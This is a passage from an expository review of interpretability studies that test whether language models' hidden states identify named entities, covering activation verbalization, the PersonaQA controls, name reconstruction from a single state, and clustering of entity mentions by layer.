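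Their remedy compares two runs. One is the usual target prompt $T$ with the inserted state, and the other is a prompt $T^*$ that contains the plain word "broccoli" and no insertion. If $l$ stands for the logits of the possible next tokens, the corrected probabilities are

$$p = \text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\, l(T) - \alpha\, l(T^*)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the inserted state gives "green" a logit of 2 and "purple" 1.5, while the plain word gives them 2 and 0. Without the correction, "green" wins with 62%. With $\alpha = 1$ the values become 2 and 3, and "purple" wins with 73%. Gong, Yang and colleagues report that this improved faithfulness by up to 33% in relative terms.

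For a name, $T^*$ could contain the words "Princess of Wales", and the correction would then favour whatever the inserted state adds to those words. The correction would also amplify noise in the state, so researchers should first test it on pairs with known answers, such as Diana and Alexandra.

### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, raise a broader criticism of every method that has a model put hidden states into words. They ask whether the descriptions reveal anything we couldn't learn from the input text. They call information "privileged" if we can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

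They reused six of the tasks on which Ghandeharioun and colleagues had tested GPT-J, such as naming a country's currency, with two target models from 2024. They added a simple baseline in which the model receives the source text and the question as ordinary text. They compared this baseline with the untrained method and with Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a model to answer questions about hidden states from all positions of a text.

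| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, no hidden states | 64% | 68% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained insertion | 38% | 27% |

The untrained method scored lowest even though it had an advantage. The researchers inserted each state at every layer in turn and counted a success if any output contained the answer.

Li and colleagues then trained separate models to reconstruct the source text from hidden states at layer 15, and had Llama answer the questions from the reconstructions. With states from every position, this method did about as well as LIT on most tasks. With a single state, it gave the right currency 44% of the time, compared with 31% for the untrained insertion, and the right sport for an athlete 49% of the time, compared with 73%. A model can therefore score well on these tasks by recovering the input and then answering from its own knowledge.

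Recovering the input would be a disappointing result for most uses of these methods, but for names it is partly what we want to know, because the state at "Smith" can only reveal "Will" if attention has brought it there. The criticism still strengthens the doubt about premise 4, because a describing model that can recover "Will" and "Smith" from the state could identify the actor even if the state doesn't already represent him.

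### Invented people

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of biographies of people who don't exist, to test whether a description contains the target model's knowledge or the describing model's. They trained only the target model on the biographies, then asked about each person's country, favourite food and so on. In one version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names. In another, they shuffled the attributes between people, and in a third they made up the attributes as well.

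With stereotypical attributes, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. With shuffled attributes, it was right only 3% of the time, and the describing model's answers matched the original stereotypes more often. The untrained insertion scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games, which Li and colleagues attribute to chance hits among many attempts. Both methods scored zero when the attributes were made up.

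They next trained the describing model on a larger set of invented people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The untrained insertion averaged 35% across the six attributes when the target model had also learned about these people, and 37% when it had not. LIT averaged 24% and 27% in the same two conditions. The scores did not depend on whether the target model knew about the people, so the correct answers did not come from its knowledge. Some of them could be guesses from the short list of options.

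This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a description as a list of facts stored in the hidden state.

### What the criticism leaves standing

Ghandeharioun and colleagues use the entity descriptions mainly to see which parts of a name the model has combined at each layer. The text-only baseline can't show this, because someone who reads "Alexander the Great" identifies Alexander right away and can't tell that the state from layer 1 would produce a description of Great Britain. The source text is the same for every layer, so changes in the description must come from the states or from how the researchers insert them. Inserting every state at the same target layer, as Hussein and colleagues did, largely rules out the second explanation.

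The errors also suggest that the describing model cannot always recover the full name, since it wrote about Johnson & Johnson when given the hidden state from the end of "Dwayne Johnson".

Li and colleagues still consider the methods promising and ask for better controls. They note that they tested relatively small models, mostly on question answering.

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues responded to the PersonaQA result by training describing models on a wider range of tasks. In one task, a model receives hidden states from a stretch of text and must write up to 20 of the tokens before or after it. They then repeated the test with their own version of the shuffled data, which has 100 people. The describing models had never received states from a model trained on this data.

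For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These gains are modest, but neither the text nor the describing model contained the facts, so at least some of them must have come through the hidden states. The target models' own performance also depended heavily on how the questions were phrased. They answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

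The reply supports trained describers more than the untrained prompts used to trace Diana and Alexander. Training could also make guessing more common, because a model that learns to predict missing text from hidden states also learns which words usually go together. Karvonen and colleagues report that their models often give wrong answers without expressing doubt.

### Writing the name back out

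Guessing is harder when the model has to reproduce the name itself, as in the Entity Lens experiment with trained task vectors. Morand and colleagues also ran a version in which the model received both the last token's state and the text where the name had appeared. With states from layer 20, Phi-2, a 2023 model, reproduced the name exactly 64% of the time from the state alone and 93% of the time when it also had the text.

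From this, Morand and colleagues conclude that models don't generally store the whole name at its last token. When the name is still in the text, the state only has to work as a pointer to it, and attention can copy the name from there.

The 93% suggests that the state indicates where the name begins and ends. Phi-2 never got above 19% on random three-token sequences, even with the text available. However, names in English news are easier to delimit because they usually start with capital letters. A control with capitalized words that don't form a name would show how much of the difference comes from capitalization.

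Morand and colleagues grouped the names by number of tokens and by how often they occur in the Pile. Longer names were harder to reproduce, but frequency was the main factor in both setups. For frequent names, the middle-layer state at the last token was usually enough to recover the whole name.

The researchers could train artificial vectors that made the model write almost any name of reasonable length, so the vector's size doesn't seem to be the obstacle for rare names.

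Unlike the argument from descriptions, which can overstate what the state holds, the conclusion that the state lacks the full name can understate it. A failure shows only that this model couldn't write the name with this task vector, and the state may still hold it. When the researchers passed the state through an extra trained linear layer, the model got more names right. As with the tuned lens, the extra successes must depend on information already in the state, so the 64% is better read as a minimum.

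### Can a model know who it is without the name?

Exact spelling is also a poor test of whether the model identified the right entity. Morand and colleagues published 20 randomly chosen failures for Phi-2 at layer 15. For "Rangoon", the model wrote "Yangon", a newer name for the same city. For "Major", it wrote "John Major", and the name presumably did refer to the British prime minister. If two in 20 is typical, about 4 percentage points of the 36% failure rate would be correct identifications, though 20 examples are too few to give a reliable rate.

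Other errors keep the general type but not the individual. "Kim Pan Keun" became "Lee Dong-kook", another Korean name, and "Wenchang" became "Changsha", another place in China. The hidden state may have represented only a Korean name or a Chinese place. Or it may have represented the right one, and the model replaced a rare spelling with a more familiar one. A few errors only rearrange letters, as when "IGLS" became "GLIS", which looks more like a failure of spelling than of recognition.

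Morand and colleagues also tried the average state over all the tokens of the name instead of the last token's state, and the model reproduced more names exactly. They then trained a linear map on 50 examples to turn the state for a landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower, into one for its country. With the last token's state, the model got 74% of the countries exactly right on new landmarks, but it did less well with the average. Since the average was better for spelling names but worse for at least one fact about what they name, we can't use one ability as a measure of the other.

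### One name for two things, two names for one

If a model has resolved a name, its hidden states should differ between the country Georgia and the US state, and be similar for two names of the same team. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested this without having a model generate text. The study used five open models released between 2019 and 2024, and about 164,500 sentences that mention 7,877 entities.

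They computed the centre of each entity's hidden states and assigned every mention to the nearest centre. Purity is the share of mentions in a cluster that belong to its most common entity, and inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that land in its own cluster. They combined the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{purity} \cdot \text{inverse purity}}{\text{purity} + \text{inverse purity}}$$

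Suppose the country Georgia has ten mentions. Eight of them are nearest to its own centre, and so are two mentions of the US state. Purity and inverse purity are both 8/10, so the score is 0.8.

The researchers plotted this score against the difficulty of the names and summarized the results as the area under the curve, which has a maximum of 1. The best layers scored 0.8 to 0.9 for names that several entities share, and 0.66 to 0.8 for entities with several names. In Llama 2 7B, the area rose from 0.38 at the embeddings to 0.87 at layer 8 for shared names, and from 0.30 to 0.81 for entities with several names. Both fell in later layers.

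The hidden states scored lower when an entity's names had little in common. For example, the basketball club Saski Baskonia also appears as "Taugrés", and its score in Llama 2 7B was only 0.5.

The scores for shared names are more informative, because most names in the full data refer to only one thing. Word vectors that ignore context can't distinguish the two Georgias, yet they scored 0.85 on the full data, compared with 0.90 to 0.91 for the Llama and Mistral models.

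These results fit the idea that a model identifies entities within roughly its first quarter of layers, but we can't compare layer 8 directly with the layers in the description experiments. Sakata and colleagues gave the model every sentence twice and used the second mention, so the model had already read what comes after the name. A fair test required this, since the clue to which Georgia is meant may come at the end of the sentence. But the experiment therefore doesn't show when the model resolves a name on first reading.

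They also reduced each state to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the correct entity labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. The clusters therefore show that a simple linear method can extract the information, not that the information dominates the full state. Because the states have thousands of dimensions, the method can also find separations that arise by chance. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would show how much separation chance produces, although chance alone would not explain why the scores peak in the early layers.

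### A choice between two neighbours

Sakata and colleagues also ran an insertion test similar to the controls for Diana. They replaced X with the hidden state from a name in questions such as "Does X refer to A or B?", where A was San Diego and B was San Francisco. The wrong option was always an entity with a similar hidden state, such as Nissan for Tesla. Ten worked examples came before the question so that the model would answer only "A" or "B".

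With states from early layers, Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time across roughly 7,800 entities, and layer 4 gave the best result. Without an inserted state, it performed at chance (50%). The answer must therefore depend on the state. This supports premise 2 on a much larger scale than individual traces can. Because the model chooses between two fixed options, no one has to judge whether a description fits.

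The test gives less evidence about premise 3, because "Diego" and "Francisco" are different last words and the model could have answered without any information from earlier in the name. Pairs that share their last word, such as Dwayne Johnson and Boris Johnson, would be a stronger test. If accuracy on such pairs started at 50% and rose a few layers later, the rise would show when the first name becomes usable at the last token.

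This test still requires the model to write an answer, which researchers could avoid by using a signal inside the source run. Morand and colleagues mention one candidate, a feature that tracks how much information a model has about an entity. Ferrando and colleagues found it with sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many directions. Researchers could check whether the feature becomes active at the layer where descriptions of the same name first become correct. Activation would show that the model had recognized a familiar name, but they would still need another method to find out whose name it was.
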